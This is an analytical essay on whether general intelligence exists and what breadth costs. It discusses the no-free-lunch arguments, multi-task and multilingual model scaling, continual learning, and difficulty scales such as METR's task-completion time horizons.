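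A ban on machines that differ too much from an ordinary one would have to be very strict, because with ε = 0.01, normal environments take only seven more bits to describe on the bad machine than on the ordinary one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the problem of choosing a machine would remain, since someone still has to choose the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter consider their bad machines unnatural but know of no accepted definition of a natural one.

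An agent that sometimes tries actions that look bad can escape. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But some real environments allow irreversible mistakes, and Leike and Hutter warn that exploring thoroughly enough to guarantee success can lead an agent to make them.

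The appeal to simplicity therefore works well for a learner that receives its data from outside, and less well for an agent whose actions determine what it sees. In both cases it assumes that the world's regularities have short descriptions in the kinds of language people and computers use, which is an empirical claim. The success of science supports this claim, though scientists also concentrate on the regularities they can describe.

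### Patterns that look like noise

LeCun suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast that what people call entropy may hide structure. If he is right, most possible tasks may seem patternless only because observers are limited in the patterns they can detect.

The scrambling rule from the first section shows how this could happen. Its program is short, so Lattimore and Hutter's ideal learner could find it, but each answer takes days to compute. To anyone without the program, the answers would presumably look like coin tosses, and bzip2 wouldn't compress them. A learner with a finite budget can learn a rule only if the rule is short, quick to compute and possible to find.

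LeCun is right that a bounded learner can't always tell a task with no pattern from one whose pattern takes too much compute to find. But it doesn't follow that the motion of gas molecules, or anything else people treat as noise, has a hidden pattern.

### The problem of being human

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. He reasons that no problem-solving algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems, so intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He adds that all known intelligent systems are highly specialised. He gives the examples of the AI of the time, which could play Go or sort pictures into 10,000 categories, and the octopus, which is specialised in the problem of being an octopus (quoted in the blog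 post *Wisdom Of The Week*, 2017). He considers human intelligence specialised too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded within weeks in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He rejected Chollet's reading of the theorems, and he seems to be right on this point. Averaged over all possible problems, a human, an octopus and a coin flip all perform equally well, so the theorems can't explain why humans can learn so many things that octopuses can't. Chollet's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise, because one can judge intelligence against a wide range of problems instead of a single one. Chollet's own later definition does this by averaging over a range of tasks.

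His evidence from actual systems is a better argument, but the part about AI is out of date. Goldblum and colleagues describe how single transformer networks now handle tasks in language, vision and tabular data that used to need separate methods. The phrase about the octopus also supports little, because any system is specialised in the problem of being itself, including one that could learn everything. The claim that humans are specialised in being human has content only if one says in advance which problems that includes. If aircraft design counts because humans turned out to be able to do it, no achievement could count against the claim.

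### How to look for missed tasks

Yudkowsky and Chollet could both accept the theorems and still disagree about which tasks the world poses. To show that people and machines systematically miss some of these tasks, researchers would need evidence that a pattern exists outside the laboratory, that it helps predict new cases, and that people and machines still can't find it with more time or data. Without evidence for the last condition, they might have missed the pattern only because they had too little time or data.

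Other animals provide some evidence of gaps in human abilities. Bats navigate by echoes, which carry useful information that most people never notice. But people discovered this and built sonar, so the gap applies only to unaided humans. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* grants that humans with computers or in organisations come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but argues that these combinations also have blind spots.

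Researchers could look for shared blind spots by generating sequences with short, fast programs, mixing them with coin tosses, and testing which ones people and different kinds of networks fail to recognise. Goldblum and colleagues cite work of this type showing that transformers fail at some simple problems with recursive structure, where a pattern contains smaller copies of itself. They attribute these failures to the fixed amount of computation a transformer does per input. People can write short programs for such problems, so this isn't a blind spot that people and machines share. Tests with planted patterns also can't show how often similar patterns occur in the world.

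For that, researchers would have to search measurements that scientists treat as noise, such as the errors left over after a good weather forecast. They would set some of the data aside, let many methods search the rest, and test the results on the data they set aside. A method that guesses at random has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of predicting at least 52% of 10,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no outcomes correctly. A search through 100,000 methods would produce about three such results by luck, so the methods that pass would need a second test on fresh data.

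A success would show that people had been missing a pattern until then. A failure would show less, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable and so no search can establish that a large body of data has no pattern. Researchers could claim only that certain methods found nothing within a stated amount of computing time, and those methods would miss a pattern requiring as much computation as the scrambling rule.

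## What breadth costs when tasks share structure

People who agree on which tasks count can still disagree about whether covering more of them makes an agent worse at each. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it does, because the agent has to divide finite energy among more tasks. Their argument depends on the assumption that the energy an agent uses on one task doesn't help with the others.

### A shared part and a separate part

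Suppose every task needs 100 units of some resource, such as memory. Of these, s units are shared by all tasks and u units are specific to that task. Separate systems for n tasks need n × (s + u) units, but a single system needs the shared part only once, so it needs s + n × u. With s = 90 and u = 10, five separate systems need 500 units in total, while a single system for all five tasks needs 140.

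| Shared part s | Own part u | Cost of five tasks together | Tasks covered with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 300 | 19 |
| 90 | 10 | 140 | 91 |
| 99 | 1 | 104 | 901 |

With s = 0, a single system saves nothing, and the argument from finite energy is right. With s = 90, an agent can cover 91 tasks with 1,000 units, because it needs only about 11 units per task instead of 100. The argument still holds for infinitely many tasks if u is above zero, because any finite budget eventually runs out. But it doesn't show how soon that happens, or that an agent with units to spare gets worse when it takes on another task.

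*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) studies networks with one module that all tasks share and a separate module for each task. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) analyses when sharing helps. Correlated tasks can use the same bits, but tasks that are only weakly related compete for capacity, and performance on some of them inevitably suffers.

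### When tasks get in each other's way

In the model, the shared part suits every task equally well, but in practice it may not. Training on one task can improve performance on another (*positive transfer*) or worsen it (*negative transfer*).

Suppose two tasks share a network with a single setting, w. Task A works best with w = 1 and task B with w = −1, and each task's error is the squared distance between w and its best value. Two separate networks, one for each task, would have no error. One network trained equally on both tasks settles at w = 0, with an error of 1 on each. If nine-tenths of the examples come from task A, it settles at w = 0.8, with an error of 0.04 on A and 3.24 on B.

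This small example has all three causes of negative transfer that *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists. The tasks need different internal representations, one has more data than the other, and their gradients conflict, meaning they push the same setting in opposite directions during training.

A second setting would remove the conflict if the network could tell which task it was doing. So extra capacity should help in some cases and not in others, and experiments have found both. In *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021), larger networks had less interference and more positive transfer, though each increase in size helped less than the last. In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023), widening the network didn't eliminate the negative transfer between two tasks, which the paper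 attributes to differences in their data.

The graph experiments also show that results from pairs of tasks are a poor guide to larger groups. Performance on one task fell after the researchers added two or more others, although each of those had helped when added alone. A single number for the shared part can't capture this.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw a parallel with biology, where improving an organism's performance in one niche often reduces it in another. A bird's beak can't be both long and short, for example, and more food wouldn't change that. Such conflicts give even an agent with plenty of resources a reason to specialise.

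### One model, many languages

Languages are a good test of what a model loses by covering more tasks, because researchers can add more of them and measure the effect on each. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early result, which Alexis Conneau and colleagues published in 2020. As they trained a model of fixed size on more languages, it eventually got worse at those with the most text, an effect known as the *curse of multilinguality*. Languages with little text benefited, especially from similar languages with more text.

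Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, worked out how much extra capacity would prevent the loss. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They estimate a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text per language. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results, and L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The exponent φ is 0.11, so adding languages increases the loss due to limited model size. The exponent ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as languages are added.

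According to this formula, a model that serves four times as many languages equally well needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it rises by a factor of 3.8. The alternative is to build four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages. This table compares the two options, with one of the separate models as the unit:

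| Resource | One broad model | Four separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 | 4 |
| Training text | 2.74 | 4 |
| Training compute | 3.8 | 4 |

Breadth therefore takes little extra memory but saves hardly any training compute. In the shared-cost model, the parameter count corresponds to an s of about 87 and a u of about 13, while training compute corresponds to an s of about 5 and a u of about 95. The argument from finite energy is nearly right about training compute but badly wrong about memory. The broad model also needs about 1.4 times as much compute for every token it reads or writes, because it is larger.

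Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other in models with 2 billion parameters. They compared training on one language alone with training on an equal mixture of that language and another. Their score is 0 if the mixed model needs twice as much text in total to reach the same loss, and negative if it needs more. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

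Some related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other. But the help often went only one way, and across all pairs the scores in the two directions were almost uncorrelated.

These negative averages are compatible with the finding that each language needs less text in a broader model. The scores come from models of fixed size, in which a second language provides useful examples but also takes up capacity. The formula counts these effects separately.

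Some of the loss in quality may come from how people train models rather than from the languages themselves. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to preserve the embeddings' quality. By that rule, going from 50 languages to 200 takes the same extra capacity as going from 200 to 800. The paper still finds that real models get worse as they cover more languages, by an amount that depends on the data, the compute and the evaluation method.

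### Routing among experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model has several versions of some of its layers, called experts, and a router that is trained to select which of them process each token. The model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether experts let a model cover more languages with less harm to its performance. They trained models on either 12 or 200 languages, then compared the loss on the same 12 at equal amounts of text per language. Each token went through one expert per layer, so adding experts left the compute per token about the same.

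| Experts | Increase in loss from 12 to 200 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

An increase of 0.0796 means the model assigns the correct next token about 8% less probability on average. With 32 experts, it assigns about 1% less. Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison at one model size with different random starting points, and 32 experts reduced the penalty by 66% to 84%. The results were less consistent on tests of particular skills. In two tests of reasoning about everyday situations and stories, experts helped less with 200 languages than with 12.

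So a model doesn't have to divide its compute per token among 200 languages. If it has enough memory, it can store what each language needs and use only a small part of that at a time. This can take a lot of memory. The largest model in the study stored 21.23 billion parameters and used 1.15 billion per token.

Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as an acknowledgement that specialisation works better, since these models get their breadth from specialised parts. But an expert isn't necessarily a specialist in one language or task. Dag and colleagues cite work showing that routers send different languages to different experts in the early and late layers, but to shared experts in the middle layers. This is closer to one large shared part with smaller separate parts than to a collection of specialists.

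The table also doesn't show that dividing parameters among experts is better than keeping them together, because the models with 32 experts had many more parameters than those with one. Dag and colleagues therefore considered the case where total storage is limited to 0.4 billion parameters. With little training compute, the best choice was a small model with 16 experts. With more compute, the best choice was a model with only 4 experts that used twice as many parameters per token. This change came at 1.62 times as much compute for 200 languages as for 12, so covering more languages favoured the model with 16 experts over a wider range of compute, but the model with 4 experts was still better beyond that range.

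Average results can also hide declines on individual tasks. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model with 32 experts from 50 languages to 200, restoring the average loss on the original 50 to its earlier level took 1.92 times the compute. Even then, 32 of the 50 were worse than before. A setup that left none of them worse off took 2.32 times the compute.

Most of this increase comes from training on text in the new languages. Training on as much text in the original 50 languages as before takes 1.75 times the compute, because the mixture now includes the new languages. Beyond that, restoring the average takes about 10% more compute, and protecting every language takes about a third more. These totals are well below the factor of 3.8 from ATLAS, partly because ATLAS assumes equal amounts of text for all languages, while here each of the 150 new languages gets much less than each of the original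 50.

### General models and specialists at the same budget

Longpre and colleagues also compared general and specialised training directly. For each of eight languages, they trained one model from scratch on that language alone and another by further training a general multilingual model on that language. Starting from the general model was usually better with less than 144 billion tokens of training, and starting from scratch was better with more than 283 billion. Between those amounts, the better method depended on the language.

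The comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the general model. That is fair if many people start from the same model, but not if someone has to build it for a single language. With this qualification, the generalist does better when the budget for a particular task is small, and the specialist does better when it is large. Longpre and colleagues have no clear explanation for why the generalist's advantage disappears.

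Goldfeder and colleagues cite the 2021 version of AlphaFold as a successful specialist. Its network design and training method were both made for predicting protein structure. But it wasn't tested against a general system with the same data and compute, so we can't tell from it how much of AlphaFold's success came from leaving out other tasks and how much came from good design or the amount of effort put into it.

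Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish specialising in a domain from using expert knowledge about it. They accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that make good use of more compute tend to beat those that rely on expert knowledge. They expect that building a system to fold proteins will require less and less knowledge of proteins, but that the system will still do better if it specialises in proteins.

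DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, and beat leading programs written for each game. But its developers trained a separate network for each one. This supports both Hassabis's emphasis on what a system can learn and LeCun's claim that the finished skills are specialised. The result doesn't show whether one network of the same size could have played all three games equally well.

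### Relearning instead of remembering

An agent without enough memory for all its tasks can still cover them one at a time by relearning each task when it comes up. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a program that predicts electricity prices across two seasons, each with a price pattern that never changes. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A network too small to store both does better if it relearns each pattern when its season returns. People do something similar when they relearn how to fill in their tax forms every year.

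Suppose each season lasts 182 days, relearning takes 5 days, and predictions are useless without the right pattern. A network that relearns each season makes good predictions 97% of the time, while one that keeps a single pattern does so 50% of the time. If the seasons lasted six days, relearning would leave only one good day in six, and keeping one pattern would be better. Shared structure also reduces how much the network has to relearn. If 90 of the 100 units for each pattern are the same, it has to replace only 10 each time.

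Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that constant adjustment can beat any method that settles on a fixed solution, even when the problem never changes. They demonstrated this on a small artificial problem and on the game of Go. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) studies agents that can retain only a limited amount of information about their past, and also argues that continual learning is useful in unchanging environments.

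Khurram Javed and Sutton call the idea behind this the *big world hypothesis*. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarizes it as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. That limit plausibly applies to an agent that has to deal with a whole economy, but not to a thermostat.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a program running inside its environment, which is itself an unlimited computer. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. An agent there takes up a finite number of cells, so the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is.

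They then give the agent a goal, which they call *interactivity*:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Here "future" and "past" mean the agent's later and earlier inputs and outputs. The second quantity is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past as input. An agent whose inputs and outputs are always 0 has an interactivity near zero, because its future is simple. If they are independent coin tosses, its interactivity is also near zero, because the past doesn't help to predict the future. An agent that stores 1,000 coin tosses and then repeats them has an interactivity of about 1,000, because its future is complex but a short program can copy it from the past. The agent needs 1,000 bits of memory to do this.

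Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity depends on its capacity. Interactivity can't be computed in general, so they also define a version based on prediction errors. This score is the total error the agent's predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the total it would make if it kept learning. If those totals are 50 and 20, the score is 30. They prove that an agent trying to maximize this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

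The second half of that result follows almost directly from the definition, because if the predictor stops learning, the two sets of errors are the same and the score is zero. So the theorem doesn't show that every agent in a big world should keep learning. A fixed policy may work well for an agent with a different goal. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt speculative.

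Another experiment tested the goal on agents that observe only their own actions. One kind chose its actions with a deep nonlinear network, and another with a deep network that can compute only linear functions. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept up its score by producing a wave that changed over time. Making the linear network deeper increased its score a lot, while making it wider increased it only slightly. However, the predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favored the linear network, and the experiment had no outside tasks.

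For more ordinary goals, whether an agent should retain what it has learned depends on how long each task lasts. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on all the tasks it has met so far with one that starts over for each task, using the same compute per update for both. Past knowledge can give the first learner a head start, but old tasks that conflict with the current one leave it with a lasting error.

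Suppose starting again adds 50 points of error in total before the learner masters the task, while retaining everything adds 0.1 points per step for as long as the task lasts. Retaining is then better until the task exceeds 500 steps, a threshold that Lanzillotta and colleagues call the *critical task duration*. If old tasks don't cause a lasting error, this threshold doesn't exist, and retaining can remain the better choice.

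Experiments on image classification and reinforcement learning showed the same effects. When tasks drifted gradually, a learner that trained only on a window of recent tasks did better than both extremes. The learners had equal budgets of training compute, but the budgets did not count the memory needed to store old examples. For an agent that is also short of memory, the case for forgetting is stronger than this comparison suggests.

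## Whether difficulty puts tasks in one order

Saying that a system covers tasks up to some level of difficulty means little if tasks that are hard for one kind of agent are easy for another. The standard example is Moravec's paradox, in which walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the reverse.

Suppose that tasks A, B, C and D get harder for people in that order and easier for machines. People can do only A and B, and machines can do only C and D. On a difficulty scale based on people, a person solves the two easiest tasks and has a normalised generality of 1, while a machine solves only the two hardest and scores −1. On a scale based on machines, the scores swap, so which one appears more general depends entirely on whose scale the researcher used.

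Intrinsic difficulty depends on the resources a task requires rather than on who attempts it, but it still may not order tasks correctly for every agent, because agents don't all start with the same help. Evolution has already fitted human brains and bodies for walking, so a child has much less left to work out than an engineer who has to build a walking robot from nothing. Kt measures the resources a task requires on a standard machine that starts with no help, and no real agent starts that way. Whether one scale fits different agents well enough to be useful is therefore an empirical question.

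### The 2021 measurements

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues looked for an answer in tests of people, animals and programs. They also wanted to check Spearman's hypothesis that general intelligence shows up less strongly in more able groups. In their terms, this would mean that more capable agents are less general.

In the first test, 496 people each tried 23 mazes, looking for the route that collected the most yellow dots. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of the people scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail the easier mazes and solve the harder ones. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so the abler people were about as general as the others.

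The scale ordered these mazes by difficulty only weakly, since an agent that solves 55% of the easier half of a test and 45% of the harder half already scores about 0.32.

The second test used letter series, with difficulty based on Levin's Kt. The 48 participants had an average normalised generality of 0.45. Generality had a correlation of 0.36 with capability, so more capable people tended to be somewhat more general. This is the paper's best evidence for intrinsic difficulty, because the researchers calculated Kt without any data from people and it still partly predicted which series people would find hard. But the test used only one kind of task, and as shown earlier, a 60–40 split between the easier and harder halves is enough for a score of 0.45.

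Twelve programs took the same test. Two built around arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people because they missed simple series that followed other patterns. The measure therefore detected specialisation without anyone first sorting the series into types. The results are weak evidence about current AI, since some of the programs gave the same letter every time.

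The third test compared people, macaques and six neural networks at recognising objects. Each subject saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. More distorted images counted as more difficult. Across the eight groups, capability and generality correlated at 0.92, and people came first on both. On the least distorted images, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, but none of the networks did.

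Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 0.92. The range of difficulty was small, so a group that did well on most of it almost had to have a steep curve. The results were also averages over groups, with 1,472 people in one and five macaques in another. The networks come from a study published in 2018, so their results are dated.

In the last animal test, ten rats had to tell a new odour from one they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. Difficulty was the number of odours to remember. Most rats did almost equally well at every level of difficulty, so their generality was low.

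The number of odours probably isn't what makes this task hard for a rat, since it would be odd for rats to specialise in certain numbers of odours. Low generality can mean that an agent is specialised or that the difficulty scale is wrong for it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

The choice of difficulty scale can also change which agent ranks as the most general. The paper analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When difficulty was the share of a flower's ten nearest neighbours that belong to another species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. The most general program was instead a support vector machine, which separates the species with boundaries, when difficulty was the number of yes-or-no conditions needed to classify the flower. The most capable program also changed, from a neural network to a linear method.

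### Failures on easy questions

Large language models sometimes solve advanced problems and fail elementary ones. Flawed questions cause some of these failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that correcting or removing such questions cut the average number of errors on one benchmark from 56.2 to 9.9. But almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, including on simple tasks.

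Newer models make fewer such mistakes but are not always consistent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares how often a model follows an instruction with how often it follows it in all ten similar versions of the prompt. For instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%. If the failures had been independent, the second figures would have been about 66% and 16%, so the failures cluster on certain prompts. Even so, changes that a person would hardly notice can determine whether the model succeeds.

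Human difficulty predicts only some of these failures. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to find words that fit spelling constraints. How hard people found the words left 60–80% of the variation in the models' results unexplained. Models of every family and size kept missing common words with repeated letters, such as "momma" and "papa", although they usually did best on short words.

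The order can even reverse between people and models. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a test in which people and models formed the plurals of invented words in four languages. People found English hardest, and models found Catalan hardest. A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did, plausibly because languages with more speakers have more text for models to learn from.

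Some of what makes a task easier for people also makes it easier for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles that included two GPT-5.6 models, people and models both did better when the answer was a familiar word. Most other features of the puzzles had little relation to accuracy for either group.

The same tasks also tend to be hard for different models. *RELIC* (2025) tested whether models could decide if a string follows a grammar given in the prompt. Every model's accuracy dropped to near chance as the grammars and strings got longer, and most models had trouble with the same grammars and examples. The exceptions were two small versions of GPT-4.1, which tended to label strings correct whether or not they were. A single order of difficulty may therefore work reasonably well for agents built and trained in similar ways, even if it doesn't carry over to people.

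Models' own ratings of how hard they find tasks are not a reliable scale of difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings were barely related to their success. Adding a misleading detail lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by more on problems the models had rated as easy. Part of that difference is expected, because accuracy can't fall on problems a model already fails.

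Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that average scores hide which tasks a system fails. Two systems can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They conclude that evaluators should look at the shape of the agent characteristic curve, which doesn't require assuming that intelligence is a real property or that some fixed set of tasks represents it.

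The criticism of averages is right, but their formula for the shape doesn't solve the problem. They define spread as

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves. This measures how far the successes are from their own average, whereas the 2021 formula measures how far they are from the easy end of the scale. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and one that solves only the tasks between 5 and 10 both get a spread of about 3.2. An agent that solves only the tasks between 4 and 5 gets 0.29, so it counts as the most general of the three. The argument also takes for granted that all tasks lie on one axis of difficulty, which is the point in dispute.

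### Several scales instead of one

Another response to the chess and walking example is that tasks are hard in different ways, and each way needs its own scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed 18 such scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to read and answer.

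Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level. One example is a puzzle that states how five groups overlap, two at a time, and asks what follows about the first and the last. It may be at level 4 for logical reasoning but is at level 0 for understanding other minds. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, the correlation between its ratings and their agreed ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

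A single measure of difficulty combines the length of a task with the ability it requires, and the scale for length separates them. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although none of them takes more mathematical ability. If an agent gets each sum right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated a characteristic curve for each of 15 language models on each scale. For each level of a scale, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that the demand being measured was the most likely reason for failure. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences. Like capability, ability doesn't depend on how many questions of each level are in the test.

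The models differed in their particular strengths as well as in overall ability. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason in a chain of thought were much better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though the result for understanding other minds rests on only about 300 questions. One model can therefore do better on questions that need reasoning and another on questions that need knowledge, so different questions are easy for different models.

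To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, or predictor, for each language model. Each predictor used only the 18 ratings and an estimate of how easily one could guess the answer. They measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks they had seen, 0.81 on tasks they had not seen, and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

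A fine-tuned language model that read the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. This suggests that the scales describe something that different kinds of tasks have in common. Still, 0.75 means the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop was largest for the reasoning models, partly because the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough for them. All 15 models are much weaker than the best current ones.

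Researchers could instead extract scales from the test results with factor analysis, the method behind g. But Zhou and colleagues note that these factors change whenever someone adds new models to the sample. Their *ADELE technical blog* therefore argues for choosing a moderate number of basic abilities in advance. It isn't clear that 18 scales are needed, since predictions were about as good with 11 broader scales, or with only the six most informative ones. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the 18 to choose small sets of test questions.

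Measuring difficulty on several scales weakens the case for a single order. One task is definitely easier than another only if it demands no more on any scale. If the demands were independent, we could rank half of all pairs with two scales, one pair in 32 with six, and one in 131,072 with 18. Real demands often rise together, so we can rank many more pairs than this, but not all.

An agent can still be general up to a given level if it handles every task at or below that level on every scale. But two agents with the same average ability may have different profiles, so each may fail at tasks the other can do. The current scales can't be used to compare the difficulty of chess and walking because they cover only written questions.

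### Human working time as a scale

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a task takes a human expert. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues timed people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% *time horizon* is how long a task takes people when the system succeeds at it half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

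METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number comes from an agent characteristic curve. METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time as the scale of difficulty. The curve can be written as

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^b}$$

where t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Reporting T alone is like reporting capability without generality. A second point on the curve, such as the length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time, fixes b as well.

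For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's figures from May 2026 are at least 16 hours and about 3 hours. The ratio of the two horizons shows how steep a curve is:

| Agent | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Solves every task up to some length and none beyond | 1 |
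| Has the same chance of failing in every minute of work | 3.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.7 |

The second row is a useful comparison because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, even if no single step is harder. Both Claude models have shallower curves than this effect alone would produce, so tasks of the same length must differ a good deal in how hard they are for these models. If the fitted curves hold for shorter tasks too, Mythos Preview succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks of up to about 27 minutes, and Opus 4.5 only on tasks of up to about two minutes.

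Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, but probably only a little. In the 2021 paper's terms, the spread for Opus 4.5 is about 4.5 doublings of task length. If the human times were typically wrong by a factor of two, removing that error would reduce the spread only to about 4.4 doublings.

The curve can also hide results that don't fit it. Opus 4.5 reportedly solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16 hours. A success rate of 50% can mean that a system solves every task half the time, or that it solves half of the tasks every time. The second is much more useful to anyone who can find out which half. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models about eight times on each task, so its data could be used to distinguish the two cases, although a single time horizon can't.

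Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low standard and that the graph covers only software. Both points are fair, and the first is a good reason to report the whole curve.

### How far to trust the horizons

The latest horizons are very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the task set has few very long tasks and that people have often guessed the human times for these instead of measuring them. Lee adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs tasks a model can't do to find the model's upper limit, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

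METR calls horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks, which also affects the steepness for Mythos Preview. If its true 50% horizon is 32 hours and its 80% horizon is still three hours, the ratio is 10.7, the same as for Opus 4.5. The table therefore doesn't show that the newer model is more general.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed. The time a task takes a human evidently doesn't capture everything that makes it hard for a model. If it did, tasks of equal length would be interchangeable.

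Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. He objects that the human times came from a small, biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic. For example, computers can score them automatically, and few involve scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes. These are good reasons not to apply the horizons to work in general, but they don't explain the large differences between old and new models on the same tasks.

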